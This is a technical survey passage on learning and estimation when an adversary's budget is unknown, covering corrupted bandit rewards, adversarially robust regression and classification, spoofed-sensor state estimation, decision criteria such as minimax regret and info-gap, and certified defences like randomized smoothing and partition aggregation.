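A guarantee that contains KC is of little use if a fixed share of the rewards is false. With 5% false clicks, C can reach 50,000 in a million rounds, which makes KC 100,000, the most the website can lose anyway. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies Huber's model to the observed rewards. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of one, the algorithm compares medians, and its regret grows only like log T if the gaps are large enough. At ε = 5%, the gap has to exceed 0.13, twice the median's worst-case bias, because otherwise the adversary can make two options look the same. The algorithm needs to know ε, which Agrawal and colleagues justify by proving that no valid confidence interval for the mean is possible without some upper limit on ε.

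In reinforcement learning, a choice affects both the immediate reward and the situation the learner faces next. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) also assumes that a Huber-style share of rewards is corrupted, and filters out rewards beyond a threshold when estimating each action's long-run value. Setting that threshold is much harder if the designer doesn't know the normal range of the uncorrupted rewards.

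## Proofs for perturbed inputs: attack radius or attack type unknown

In every problem so far, the adversary tampered with the training data. Now suppose that the training data are clean and the adversary changes the inputs that the trained model receives in use, moving each by at most the attack radius r. Clean data are easier to learn from, but nothing in them depends on the adversary or on r. A team with contaminated readings could at least notice that runs with different assumed budgets disagreed.

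The adversarial risk of a rule f at radius r is the share of inputs that f gets wrong after the adversary has made the worst allowed change to each:

$$L_r(f)=\Pr\big[\,f(x')\neq y\ \text{ for some } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x\,\big]$$

Here x is the original input and y its correct label. At r = 0, this is the ordinary error rate.

### No rule is best for every radius

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example that could describe a parcel scanner. The scanner measures the difference between a parcel's density and that of a banned substance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ten per cent of the parcels contain the substance, and their readings are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The other 90% are harmless, and their readings are spread evenly over the rest of the scale. If nobody tampers, the scanner makes no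 errors when it flags every parcel with a reading between −0.25 and 0.25.

An adversary who can change each reading by up to r can make banned parcels near the edge of the band look harmless, and harmless ones look banned. Harmless readings are three times as dense as banned ones, so the designer gains by narrowing the band. The error rates for four bands are:

| Readings the scanner flags | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.20 |
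|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| −0.20 to 0.20 | 2% | 4% | 12% | 28% |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 22% |
| none | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each band is best in only one column. For r below 0.125, the best band stops r short of the true edge on each side and has an error rate of 0.8r. For larger r, no rule does better than flagging nothing, which misses every banned parcel.

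Rules that tie for best under attack can still differ when nobody attacks. At r = 0.20, flagging only readings from −0.05 to 0.05 has the same 10% error rate under attack as flagging nothing, because the adversary can move every banned parcel out of that band but no harmless parcel into it. Without an attack, the band catches a fifth of the banned parcels, which lowers the error rate to 8%. It is therefore a better choice than flagging nothing for a designer unsure whether anyone will attack.

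For smooth densities, Frank gives a condition that shows how the best boundary moves with the attack radius r. Suppose a rule assigns label 0 below a point a and label 1 above it, and let p₀ and p₁ be the class densities, weighted by how common each class is. The best boundary satisfies p₁(a + r) = p₀(a − r). If 90% of readings belong to class 0 and follow a normal distribution around 0, and 10% belong to class 1 and follow one around 4, both with a standard deviation of one, the best boundary is 2.55 for r = 0 and 3.10 for r = 1. If the classes are equally common, it is 2 for every r below 2, so a designer who knows that the problem is symmetric doesn't need to know the radius.

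### Predicting a number

Suppose a team has n clean records of altitude and temperature, and predicts the temperature at a new station from its altitude, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The adversary can change the altitude that someone enters by up to r. The team assumes only that the curve has smoothness s. If s is at most 1, the temperature changes by at most order hˢ over a distance h. Larger values of s also limit how fast the slope changes. For d inputs instead of one, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, proved that the smallest worst-case average error is of order

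$$r^{\min(s,1)}\;+\;n^{-s/(2s+d)}$$

The right-hand term is the ordinary error without an attack. The attack term would remain even if the team knew the curve exactly. An attacker can make two stations 2r apart in altitude both appear at the altitude halfway between them, so the team has to give the same prediction for both. That prediction is wrong for at least one station by at least half the difference between their temperatures.

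The attack doesn't change the order of the error as long as the attack term is smaller than the ordinary error. With 10,000 records, one input and s = 2, the ordinary error is about 0.025, ignoring constants, so the critical radius is also 0.025. With a million records, the ordinary error is lower, and the critical radius falls to 0.004. The critical radius is largest at s = 1, where it is 0.046 for 10,000 records. It is smaller for rougher curves because a small move changes the temperature more, and smaller for smoother curves because the ordinary error is lower.

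A low average error doesn't by itself protect against even a tiny attack. Peng and Yang describe an estimate that is badly wrong at a huge number of isolated points. A random input almost never hits one of them, so the average error is excellent, but the adversary can always move the input onto one. The error under attack splits as follows, with f the true curve and f̂ the estimate:

$$|\hat f(x')-f(x)|\;\le\;|\hat f(x')-f(x')|\;+\;|f(x')-f(x)|$$

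The last term depends only on the curve and the attack, so the designer can reduce only the other term, by making the estimate accurate everywhere near x.

If the designer knows r and s, a piecewise polynomial fit achieves the best rate. It fits a polynomial to the records within a window around each point of a grid. The window's width is of the order of r or n^(−1/(2s+d)), whichever is larger. In the example, that width is 0.16 for every r up to 0.16. So when r is between 0.025 and 0.16, the attack increases the error, but the designer would choose the same window without knowing about the attack.

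The adaptive version uses Lepski's method, described earlier, to choose the window width at each point by comparing fits. It doesn't require r or s, but it needs an upper limit on s, which determines the degree of the polynomials, and a constant for the comparisons, which the theorem requires only to be "sufficiently large". The comparisons use only the clean records, so the estimate is the same for every radius r. It still adapts to r because it is accurate across whole neighbourhoods, which helps against attacks of any size.

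For average error, adapting increases the ordinary term by a logarithmic factor, because n/log n replaces n. In the example, this raises 0.025 to about 0.061. Once the attack term is larger than that, adapting doesn't change the order of the error. If the team cares about the largest error over all altitudes, adapting doesn't worsen the rate, because the best rate with r and s known already contains the logarithm. Peng and Yang leave open whether the loss for average error is avoidable. Without an attack, other methods avoid it for squared error, but it is unavoidable for the error at a single point, and an attack makes the average problem resemble the single-point one.

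### Predicting a label

A small change to a parcel can flip its label, whereas a small change to an altitude changes the predicted temperature only slightly. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) measures how much worse a rule does under attack than the best possible rule does without one. This excess is within a factor of two of the sum of the rule's ordinary excess error and the share of inputs that have both labels within distance r. For the scanner that flags −0.20 to 0.20, the ordinary error is 2%, and 4% of parcels lie within 0.05 of an edge. The sum is 6%, and the true figure from the table is 4%.

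Every boundary therefore costs something, even a correct one. Suppose label 1 is slightly more likely than label 0 on a small island of width h, and label 0 is more likely all around it. The designer has two options:

- Keep the island. The adversary can then flip the label of inputs near its edges, which costs an error of order r.
- Erase it by assigning label 0 throughout. This costs the width of the island times the advantage of label 1 there. If the probability of label 1 has smoothness s, that advantage can be as small as order hˢ, so the cost is of order h^(s+1).

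In the worst case, it is better to erase islands narrower than about r^(1/(s+1)). For s = 1 and r = 0.01, that width is 0.1, ten times the attack radius. In regression, smoothing over a width of about r is enough.

The total cost also depends on how many inputs are nearly ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues assume that the share of inputs whose probability of label 1 is within t of one half is at most of order t^α. If αs is below 1, the best worst-case excess is of order

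$$n^{-s(1+\alpha)/(2s+d)}\;+\;r^{\,s(1+\alpha)/(s+1)}$$

If αs is larger, the attack term is of order r, possibly with an extra logarithmic factor when αs = 1. When the probabilities are smoother in some directions than in others, only the least smooth direction affects the attack term, so a single rough feature is enough to help an adversary.

With one input, s = 1 and α = ½, the formula becomes n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). For 10,000 examples, the attack term exceeds the sample-size term once the radius passes about 0.002. In regression with the same smoothness, the threshold was 0.046, so an attack that adds little error when predicting a number may add much more when predicting a label.

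### Accuracy given up for robustness

Erasing islands makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on untouched inputs. Zhang and colleagues derive the best attack term for each limit b that the designer sets on ordinary excess error, when s is at most 1 and αs is below 1. The right-hand column of the table uses s = 1, α = ½, r = 0.01 and a million examples, and ignores constants.

| Allowed loss of ordinary accuracy | Attack term | Example |
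|---|---|---|
| Tight: b up to r^(s(1+α)) | r^(αs) | 0.10 for b = 0.001 |
| Moderate: between the two limits | r·b^(−(1−αs)/(s(1+α))) | 0.046 for b = 0.01 |
| Loose: b above r^(s(1+α)/(s+1)) | r^(s(1+α)/(s+1)) | 0.032 for b above 0.032 |

In the moderate range, any increase in the allowance for ordinary error reduces the error under attack. Outside that range, a slight increase doesn't change the order of the attack term. In the example, b = 0.001 is the smallest allowance any method can meet, because the sampling error alone is of that order.

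A classifier with the best ordinary rate therefore can't also have the best rate under attack if r shrinks to zero as n grows but stays well above the radius at which the attack term takes over. With s = 1, α = ½ and one input, this covers every r that shrinks to zero more slowly than n^(−2/3). In Zhang and colleagues' comparison for r = n^(−1/2), the best excess under attack is of order n^(−3/8), but a classifier with the best ordinary rate can't do better than order n^(−1/3). The ratio of the two rates, n^(1/24), grows without limit but is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

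This also rules out full adaptation to an unknown radius. The clean training data don't reveal the radius, so a single classifier would have to achieve the best rate both at r = 0, where it is the ordinary rate, and at every larger r. No classifier can do this for the radii discussed above. In regression, by contrast, the same estimate was nearly optimal for all radii.

The paper's adaptive classifier therefore takes r as an input and adapts only to the smoothness and α. It fits classifiers with many window widths on one part of the data, attacks each at radius r on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. It matches the best rate for that r, with no extra logarithmic factor, provided α times the average smoothness is below d. These are worst-case rates, and the trade-off can be milder for a particular problem. In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing the window width on attacked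 rather than untouched validation data helped more under attack as r increased, while ordinary error rose only modestly.

### A radius known only roughly

A designer may know r to within, say, 20%. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) studies a guarantee that suits this case. The learner faces attacks of radius r, but its error only has to match that of the best rule in a chosen class against attacks of radius (1+γ)r. For the scanner with r = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the target is 4.8%, the best error at radius 0.06, instead of 4%, the best error at radius 0.05.

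This small concession greatly reduces the number of examples that the proofs require. The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With tolerance, the number of examples needed grows linearly with the VC dimension, the number of features per example and log(1/γ). Without it, the best known general bounds grow exponentially with the VC dimension. If some rule makes no errors at the larger radius, a simple method finds a rule that makes no errors on the training data at radius (1+γ)r, then labels each new input by a majority vote of that rule's answers within distance γr. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that some such change to the rule is necessary, because a learner restricted to the original class can fail even when the class has VC dimension 1.

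### Learning without knowing the type of change

The designer may also not know what kind of change to expect, for example whether an adversary will alter a few pixels a lot or all of them a little. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) assumes nothing about the changes and lets the learner learn about them by interacting with an attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner) assumes that the designer has a list of possible types that includes the true one. The list may be infinite, for example with one type for each maximum size of change r.

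Much depends on whether the learner has a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a rule and an example, and the oracle either confirms that no allowed change defeats the rule there or returns a change that does. For classes of finite VC dimension, the main results are:

| What the designer knows about the attack | Does some rule in the class withstand it completely? | Help | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
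| A move of unknown radius | Yes | None | Yes |
| A move of unknown radius | Not necessarily | None | Not in general |
| A move of unknown radius | Not necessarily | Oracle | Yes |
| One of several types, each of unknown radius | Yes | None | Not in general |
| One of several types, each of unknown radius | Yes | Oracle | Yes |
| Nothing | Not necessarily | Oracle | Only if the Littlestone dimension is finite |

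"Learnable" means that, with enough examples, the learner comes as close as desired to the best rule in the class for the true attack. The definition does not limit computing time.

**Unknown radius.** If some rule makes no errors under the true attack, the learner can look for the largest radius at which a rule makes no errors on the training data. Overestimating r does no harm, because a rule that withstands moves of 0.2 also withstands moves of 0.1. This argument fails when every rule makes some errors. In the scanner example, the best error is 4% at r = 0.05 and 10% at r = 0.20, and no single rule comes within one percentage point of the best error at both radii. This happens even though the bands centred on zero have a VC dimension of only 1, and more clean data wouldn't help.

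An oracle solves the problem because its answers depend on the true radius. Lechner and colleagues list the subsets of the training data that some rule can label without error under attack, ordered by the radius that rule withstands. They then use binary search to find where the true radius falls in the list. With m training examples, this takes at most about m² questions to the oracle, but the list can have 2^m entries, so the method works in principle but does not give a practical learner.

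Suppose the adversary may use any of four ways of measuring distance, each with an unknown radius. If some rule withstands the true attack completely, the learner can train one rule for each measure and use the oracle to choose among the four. Without the oracle, the learner may fail even when there are only two possible measures.

The oracle can also fail on less orderly lists. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, half of the inputs are at −3 with label 1 and half are at 3 with label 0. The adversary can move negative inputs by up to a and positive ones by up to b, where a + b = 6. The two ranges just meet, so only a threshold at a − 3 protects both groups. With any other threshold, the adversary can cause every input in one group to be misclassified, which makes the error 50%. No fixed number of questions to the oracle can determine a exactly.

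The learner can avoid this result if it is allowed to abstain. Lechner and colleagues penalize it for abstaining on untouched inputs but not on altered ones. The learner can then use two rules, one with a threshold near 3 and the other with a threshold near −3, and answer only where they agree. It labels the untouched inputs correctly and abstains between the thresholds, without needing the oracle. For some classes, the same idea works against every possible type of attack if some rule in the class withstands the attack completely. Here the learner answers only where all rules that fit the training data agree. But an adversary can make such a learner abstain at will, which is acceptable only if someone can handle the refused cases.

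**No knowledge of the attack.** If the designer has no list of possible attacks, what is learnable depends on the *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure than the VC dimension. It is the number of mistakes the best learner may have to make when examples arrive one at a time, in the worst order, and some rule in the class labels them all correctly. For 1,025 thresholds on a line it is 10, because each mistake can halve the number of candidates. For all thresholds on the line it is infinite, although their VC dimension is 1.

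When some rule withstands the attack completely, Montasser and colleagues use such a one-at-a-time learner as follows:

1. Start with any rule and ask the oracle to attack it on each training example.
2. Whenever an attack succeeds, give the altered input and its correct label to the learner, which updates the rule.
3. Repeat until a full pass produces no successful attack.

The number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension. The method needs a number of examples proportional to that dimension. For a more complicated method, the number of examples depends instead on the VC dimension and a related quantity, but the method may ask exponentially many questions. A lower bound shows that for thresholds the number of questions must grow with the Littlestone dimension, even if the learner knows the clean data distribution.

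A perfect oracle is a strong assumption, however. Montasser and colleagues point out that whoever programs it must specify the allowed changes, and that the computation is generally intractable even for simple sets of changes. They therefore also consider an imperfect attacker, such as an existing attack program. The learner keeps updating until one rule has survived enough attacks in a row. The guarantee covers future attacks by the same program, as long as it doesn't adapt, but a stronger program may still defeat the rule.

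In their remaining model, the learner is attacked while in use. After each successful attack, it sees the altered input, learns the correct label and updates its rule. If some rule in the class withstands all the attacks, the number that succeed is at most the Littlestone dimension, even if the attacker changes tactics. For the 1,025 thresholds, an attacker can succeed at most 10 times against the best learner, and for every learner there is an attacker who succeeds at least five times.

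## Spoofed sensors: how many can be false, and how to plan when an attack is uncertain

When an adversary spoofs sensors, the budget is a count: the adversary controls q of the p sensors and leaves the rest alone.

Five noiseless sensors each report the position of a railway wagon along a track. The wagon is at 100 metres, but two of the sensors are spoofed and report 250. The other three report 100. If the team knows that at most two sensors can be false, it can trust any position that three sensors report, because at least one of those three must be correct.

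If three sensors are false and all report 250, the majority is wrong. More readings don't help, because the data would look the same if the wagon really stood at 250 metres and an adversary had spoofed the two sensors that report 100. A team that assumed at most two false sensors would report 250 with full confidence.

### From a majority to p − 2q

Most systems move, and their sensors measure different things. Suppose the wagon now rolls along the track, with three sensors for its position and two for its speed. Control engineers call a system *observable* from a group of sensors if their readings over time, together with the known laws of motion, determine the system's full state, which here is position and speed. One position sensor is enough, since successive positions give the speed, but the two speed sensors together are not, because the wagon's starting position can't be worked out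 from its speed.

Without noise, the team can recover the state when up to q of its p sensors are false if and only if the system is observable from every group of p−2q sensors. To show that this is sufficient, suppose two states each fit the data with at most q false sensors. Then at least p−2q sensors fit both states, and since those sensors determine the state, the two states are the same. The condition is also necessary. If some group of p−2q sensors can't distinguish two states, the adversary can make q of the other 2q sensors report the wrong state while the remaining q report the right one, and the team can't tell which q are false.

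Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) that error-correcting codes follow the same rule. A code can correct q wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2q+1 places.

The team can tolerate one false sensor on the wagon because any three of the five sensors include a position sensor. Five sensors of the same kind could tolerate two false ones, but here that would require recovering the state from any single sensor, and a speed sensor isn't enough. If an adversary shifts two position sensors by 50 metres, the two false position readings outnumber the one true reading, and both speed readings are consistent with either position.

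Noise makes exact recovery impossible, and the team may settle for an error that stays bounded. Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator*, prove that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for this. After any 2q sensors are removed, anything the remaining sensors can't detect must die away by itself. Damping stops the wagon's sway on its springs, for example, so the team doesn't need spare sensors for it. Position doesn't die away, so the limit of one false sensor still applies.

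### Estimating the state when q is known

For a moving system with Gaussian noise, Mishra and colleagues search for a group of sensors that behaves as if it were honest:

1. List every group of p−q sensors.
2. For each group, run a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next state from the laws of motion and corrects the prediction with each new reading.
3. Compare the group's readings with its filter's estimates over a long period. If the mismatch is no larger than ordinary noise would cause, accept the group and use its estimate.

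At least one group has no spoofed sensors, and it passes with high probability. The search may also accept a group with spoofed sensors, but they can't have distorted the estimate much. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), a shorter version of the work, shows why when the state is a single number. Since p−q is larger than q, every group contains an unspoofed sensor, and an estimate that fits that sensor's readings over a long period can't be far from the truth.

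The average squared error is then guaranteed to be at most that of a Kalman filter on the worst group of p−q honest sensors, plus a margin that shrinks as the period grows. No method can guarantee a lower error, because the adversary can make the q most useful sensors report zero. In the long run, then, no attack does more damage than disabling those sensors. The guarantee holds only if the adversary keeps to the same q sensors throughout and can't predict future noise.

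Checking every group can take a lot of computing time. Five sensors with two false give 10 groups to check, but 50 sensors with ten false give about 10 billion. Mishra and colleagues shorten the search with a logic solver. When a group fails the test, the program looks for a smaller set of sensors within it that must include a false one, then skips every other group containing that set. Nakahira and Mo note that the worst case still grows combinatorially. Their estimator also runs one filter per group.

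### Planning for too many false sensors, or too few

All of these methods need q as an input. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, allow a calculation of what a wrong value costs. They study a fixed quantity, such as the position of a parked wagon, which p sensors measure over k rounds. For identical sensors, the best method is the trimmed mean of the sensors' averages over time, with q of them dropped at each end. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the probability of an error larger than δ then falls roughly like

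$$e^{-E\,k\,\delta^{2}/(2\sigma^{2})},\qquad E=p-2q$$

A plain average of E honest sensors has the same exponent, so by this measure the system is equivalent to E honest sensors. With five sensors, E is 5 if none are false, 3 if one is, and 1 if two are. Each false sensor lowers the count by two, as each false data point does in Peng and Neykov's result. The guarantee of Mishra and colleagues involves p−q sensors instead because it concerns the average error over a long period, whereas E describes how quickly large errors become rare.

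When the assumed number of spoofed sensors differs from the true number, E follows from the most likely way for noise in the honest sensors to push the answer off by δ. For example, the median of five honest sensors is off by δ only if at least three of them are, so E is 3.

| Assumed number of false sensors | E if none are false | E if one is false | E if two are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average of all five) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
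| 1 (average of the middle three) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 (the median) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A zero means the adversary can cause any error it likes, however long the team measures. Designing for two false sensors, the most that can be tolerated, avoids every zero, but if nobody attacks, the team needs about 1.7 times as many rounds as with a plain average to make large errors equally rare. Each method is best in only one column. Ren and colleagues say it is hard to design an estimator that performs well both when the number of false sensors is as assumed and when it is smaller, and they leave estimators that don't depend on q to future work.

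### Keeping every plausible state

A team that can't rule out a false majority can report all the states that fit the data instead of a single answer. Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, do this for noise with known limits. At each moment their algorithm takes four steps:

1. From the previous set of possible states, compute every state the system could have reached by now.
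2. For each sensor, keep the states that are consistent with its reading.
3. For each group of p−q sensors, keep the states on which the whole group agrees.
4. Return the union of what all the groups have kept.

At least one group is entirely honest, so the true state is always in the union. This holds without an honest majority, even if the adversary switches to different sensors at every step. All but one sensor can be false, provided that the system is observable from each sensor alone. The wagon would not meet this condition, because its full state can't be determined from either of its two speed sensors alone.

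In one of their examples, three sensors measure a state whose true value is 4, with noise of at most 0.1. Two of the sensors are false, and both give readings near −6. The algorithm returns two intervals, from −6.12 to −5.90 and from 3.83 to 4.03. One of them contains the true value, but the data don't show which.

Planning for more false sensors makes the set larger even when the adversary falsifies fewer than planned. If only one of the three sensors is false and the team plans for one, the set runs from 3.88 to 4.03, a length of 0.15. If the team plans for two, it has to keep every value that any single sensor reports. The total length rises to 0.45, and the set includes a false region nearly ten units from the true one.

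The adversary can only create false regions that are reachable from the previous set. In the example, the laws of motion confine the state to between −20 and 20, so the algorithm would discard a reading of 1,000. The number of regions is a more serious problem, because each region can produce one new region per group at every step. Three groups could produce up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, regions after ten steps. Niazi and colleagues remove regions that lie inside others and merge those that overlap, though merging loses some precision. They have no proof that the set stays small when more than half of the sensors are false.

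A safe decision can be possible even when the sensor readings fit several states. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, apply this idea to a drone that must stay within a permitted area and has two sensors for each coordinate of its position and velocity. If an adversary shifts one position sensor by a constant distance, the velocity readings fit both positions, and the drone can't tell which is right. The filter therefore chooses the command closest to the autopilot's among those that are safe for every plausible state. It requires the state to be observable after any q sensors are removed, instead of any 2q. If no such command exists, the drone receives a command to stop. Planning for more false sensors therefore restricts this drone's movement, since a larger set of plausible states leaves fewer safe commands.

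### Capping the error under attack

If attacks are rare, always planning for the worst case makes estimates less accurate most of the time. In *Gaussian Estimation under Attack Uncertainty*, Javidi, Kaspi and Tyagi instead minimise the error in normal operation while capping the error under attack.

In their model, the quantity of interest follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example the distance between a wagon and its planned position. Normally the sensor reports it exactly. An adversary may add Gaussian noise with any variance from 5 to 50. With a cap of 2 on the squared error under attack, the choices include:

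| Rule | Squared error, no attack | Worst squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading | 0 | 50 |
| Multiply it by 0.02 (the pure worst-case rule) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Multiply it by 0.16 (the best multiple under the cap) | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Trust readings between −2.5 and 2.5, otherwise answer 0 | 0.10 | 1.88 |

The pure worst-case rule nearly ignores the sensor, so it loses almost all of the sensor's value on ordinary days. The cutoff rule does far better than any fixed multiple because it uses the size of the reading as a sign of tampering. Javidi and colleagues likewise find that rules that multiply the reading by a constant are far from optimal unless an attack is certain or impossible.

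The cutoff rule also depends less on the assumed budget. If the adversary's variance is 500 instead of 50, the error of the 0.16 rule rises to about 14, while the cutoff rule's error stays below 1.9 for every variance. The cutoff rule's error is highest at a variance of about 8, because stronger noise usually pushes the reading past the cutoff. However, the rule gives this protection only against random noise. An adversary who knew the true value could report a reading of magnitude 2.5 with the opposite sign and raise the average squared error to about 11.

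### Putting probabilities on budgets

Choosing a cap is equivalent to choosing a probability of attack, because a stricter cap gives more weight to the error under attack. A team that can estimate this probability can therefore minimise the average error directly. The estimate can be rough. Among the four rules in the table, the cutoff rule has the lowest average error for any attack probability between 0.2% and 49%, if the adversary always uses the noise worst for the chosen rule.

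The team can also give a probability to each possible number of false sensors. But if an adversary can cause an unlimited error, even a tiny probability of two false sensors makes the average error of the first two methods in the five-sensor table infinite, so the median is the best choice. The probabilities affect the choice only if the error is limited, for example because the track is one kilometre long.

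### Minimising regret

A designer without probabilities can compare each method with what someone who knew the budget would have achieved. The shortfall is the regret, and the minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the method whose largest regret is smallest. (In the earlier bandit problems, regret meant lost reward over time.)

In the five-sensor table, the best values of E are 5, 3 and 1. The average of all five sensors falls short of these by at most 3, the average of the middle three by at most 1, and the median by at most 2, so the middle three are the minimax-regret choice. Yet that method fails completely if two sensors are false, and its regret is small there only because even the best method is worth just one sensor. If the designer measures the shortfall as a ratio instead of a difference, the choice changes to the median, which is at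 worst a factor of 5/3 below the best, while the other two methods are infinitely worse. Ratios are the safer measure where a method can fail completely.

### Charging the adversary for larger deviations

The designer can also allow every possible deviation from the model but subtract a penalty that grows with its size. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, study such criteria for economists who don't fully trust their models. If P is the actual distribution of the data, c(P) its penalty and V the worst penalised loss, then

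$$\text{expected loss under }P\;\le\;V+c(P)\qquad\text{for every }P$$

The guarantee weakens gradually as P moves away from the model. A fixed budget is the special case where the penalty is zero within the limit and infinite outside it, so the guarantee ends at the limit.

The designer still has to choose the penalty, and a common choice, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is poorly suited to spoofing. It measures how strongly data from P would, on average, count against the model. With this penalty, squared error and no further restrictions, Andrews and colleagues find that the maximum-likelihood estimate is optimal in large samples. For Gaussian readings, that estimate is the average, which a single false sensor can ruin. Extreme readings are so improbable under a Gaussian model that they incur an enormous penalty, but a spoofer can produce them with no extra effort.

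### Fixing a target

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from the result that the designer needs. The designer sets a largest acceptable loss L and asks how big a budget each method M can withstand before its loss exceeds L:

$$\hat q(M)=\max\Big\{q:\ \max_{A\in\mathcal{A}(q)}\mathrm{loss}(M,A)\le L\Big\}$$

The designer then picks the method that withstands the most. This is called robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough result.

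If the railway needs E to be at least 1, the median is the best choice because it meets that target with up to two false sensors. If the railway needs E to be at least 3, the median meets the target only when no sensor is false, while the middle three still meet it with one false sensor. The higher target therefore favours the middle three, even though they tolerate fewer false sensors at the lower target.

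Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, objects that info-gap theory is worst-case analysis in another form. Its formula contains a maximum over attacks, and one can rewrite the problem as a standard worst-case one. In the rewritten problem, each pair of a method and a budget q scores q if the loss stays within L under every attack of that size, and minus one otherwise. Choosing the pair with the best worst-case score gives the same answer as info-gap theory. In the example, a target of 3 leads to the middle three, which is also the worst-case choice for a designer who assumes one false sensor.

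Ben-Haim replies that the two approaches need different information and can lead to different decisions. A worst-case designer has to specify how many sensors an adversary might control. The railway may not know that number, but it may know how accurate its braking system needs to be. The decisions can differ because, for example, a designer who guards against two false sensors chooses the median, while one who needs E to be at least 3 does not choose it.

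Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim's reply is a good reason to use the method when the requirement is better known than the threat. But the team still has to think about the adversary, because knowing that the middle three withstand one false sensor is reassuring only if there is some reason to believe that nobody can spoof two.

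## Certificates computed for trained models

A certificate answers the info-gap question for a single prediction of a trained model by proving how large an attack the prediction would withstand. For example, it might prove that no change smaller than 0.6 to a photo alters the photo's label, or that the label would stay the same after any nine changes to the training data. The designer doesn't have to assume a budget first, because the calculation gives one for each prediction.

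The proof covers only the stability of a prediction, not its correctness. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction "certified stable" if no allowed attack changes it, and "certified correct" if it also matches the true label. A model that labels every photo "cat" is certified stable against all attacks but useless. The true label of a new photo is unknown, so predictions made after deployment can usually be certified only as stable.

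The certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certificates reach that budget. As the budget grows, this share falls from the model's ordinary accuracy towards zero. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an example for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. One defence has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed training labels and cannot certify anything beyond 500. Someone who believes that at most 300 labels are false can therefore count on at least 50% accuracy, but would have no guarantee if the number could be as high as 600.

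The adaptive confidence intervals described earlier are wide because they have to be valid at every budget at once. A curve avoids this by giving a separate claim for each budget, but the reader can't determine from the curve which claim applies.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing, which certifies predictions against attacks on inputs, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
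2. Let the model label each copy.
3. Return the most frequent label, and estimate the probability p that a noisy copy receives it.

If an adversary moves the input by a distance r that is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the moved input look much like those of the original. The labels therefore can't change much. In the worst case, the copies that receive the top label all lie on the side facing away from the move. Their share then falls from p to

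$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The lower bound on the top class's probability under noise stays above one half as long as the perturbation size r is below σΦ⁻¹(p), so σΦ⁻¹(p) is the certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this result in 2019. It holds for any model because the proof depends only on the noise distribution.

The radius is 0.64 with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, and 0.58 with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99. Doubling the noise adds only about 10% to the radius here because the model predicts the top class less often on the noisier copies. If p at σ = 0.5 had been below 0.88, the larger noise would have given the smaller radius.

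The designer has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If all 10,000 noisy copies of an input receive the same label, the designer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993. This gives a radius of 3.2σ, the largest any input can get with that many copies. With 100,000 copies, the maximum rises only to 3.8σ.

The protection that a radius of 0.64 gives depends on the attack. A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Within a Euclidean distance of 0.64, an attacker can change every value by about three of the 255 brightness steps. But turning a single black pixel white moves the image a distance of 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover a sticker that makes this change to even one pixel.

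### Splitting the training data

To defend against poisoning, a designer can limit how many models' votes each false example affects. Levine and Feizi introduced a widely used version, deep partition aggregation, in 2021. The designer splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each part only, and has the models vote on each new input.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and for some photo 31 models vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 7 vote "fox". Each training example belongs to one part, so changing one example changes at most one vote. The most damaging change turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the 19-vote lead of "cat" over "dog" by two. After nine such changes "cat" still wins 22 to 21, but after ten it loses 21 to 22, so the certificate covers nine changed examples. In general, the certificate covers half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

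The designer assigns each example to a part by a fixed calculation on the example's own content, so adding or deleting an example affects only one part. If the designer instead dealt the examples out in order, one inserted example would push all later ones into different parts and could affect every model. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new examples may belong to different parts. If the adversary can change only labels, the designer can leave the labels out of the calculation, and each changed label then counts as one change.

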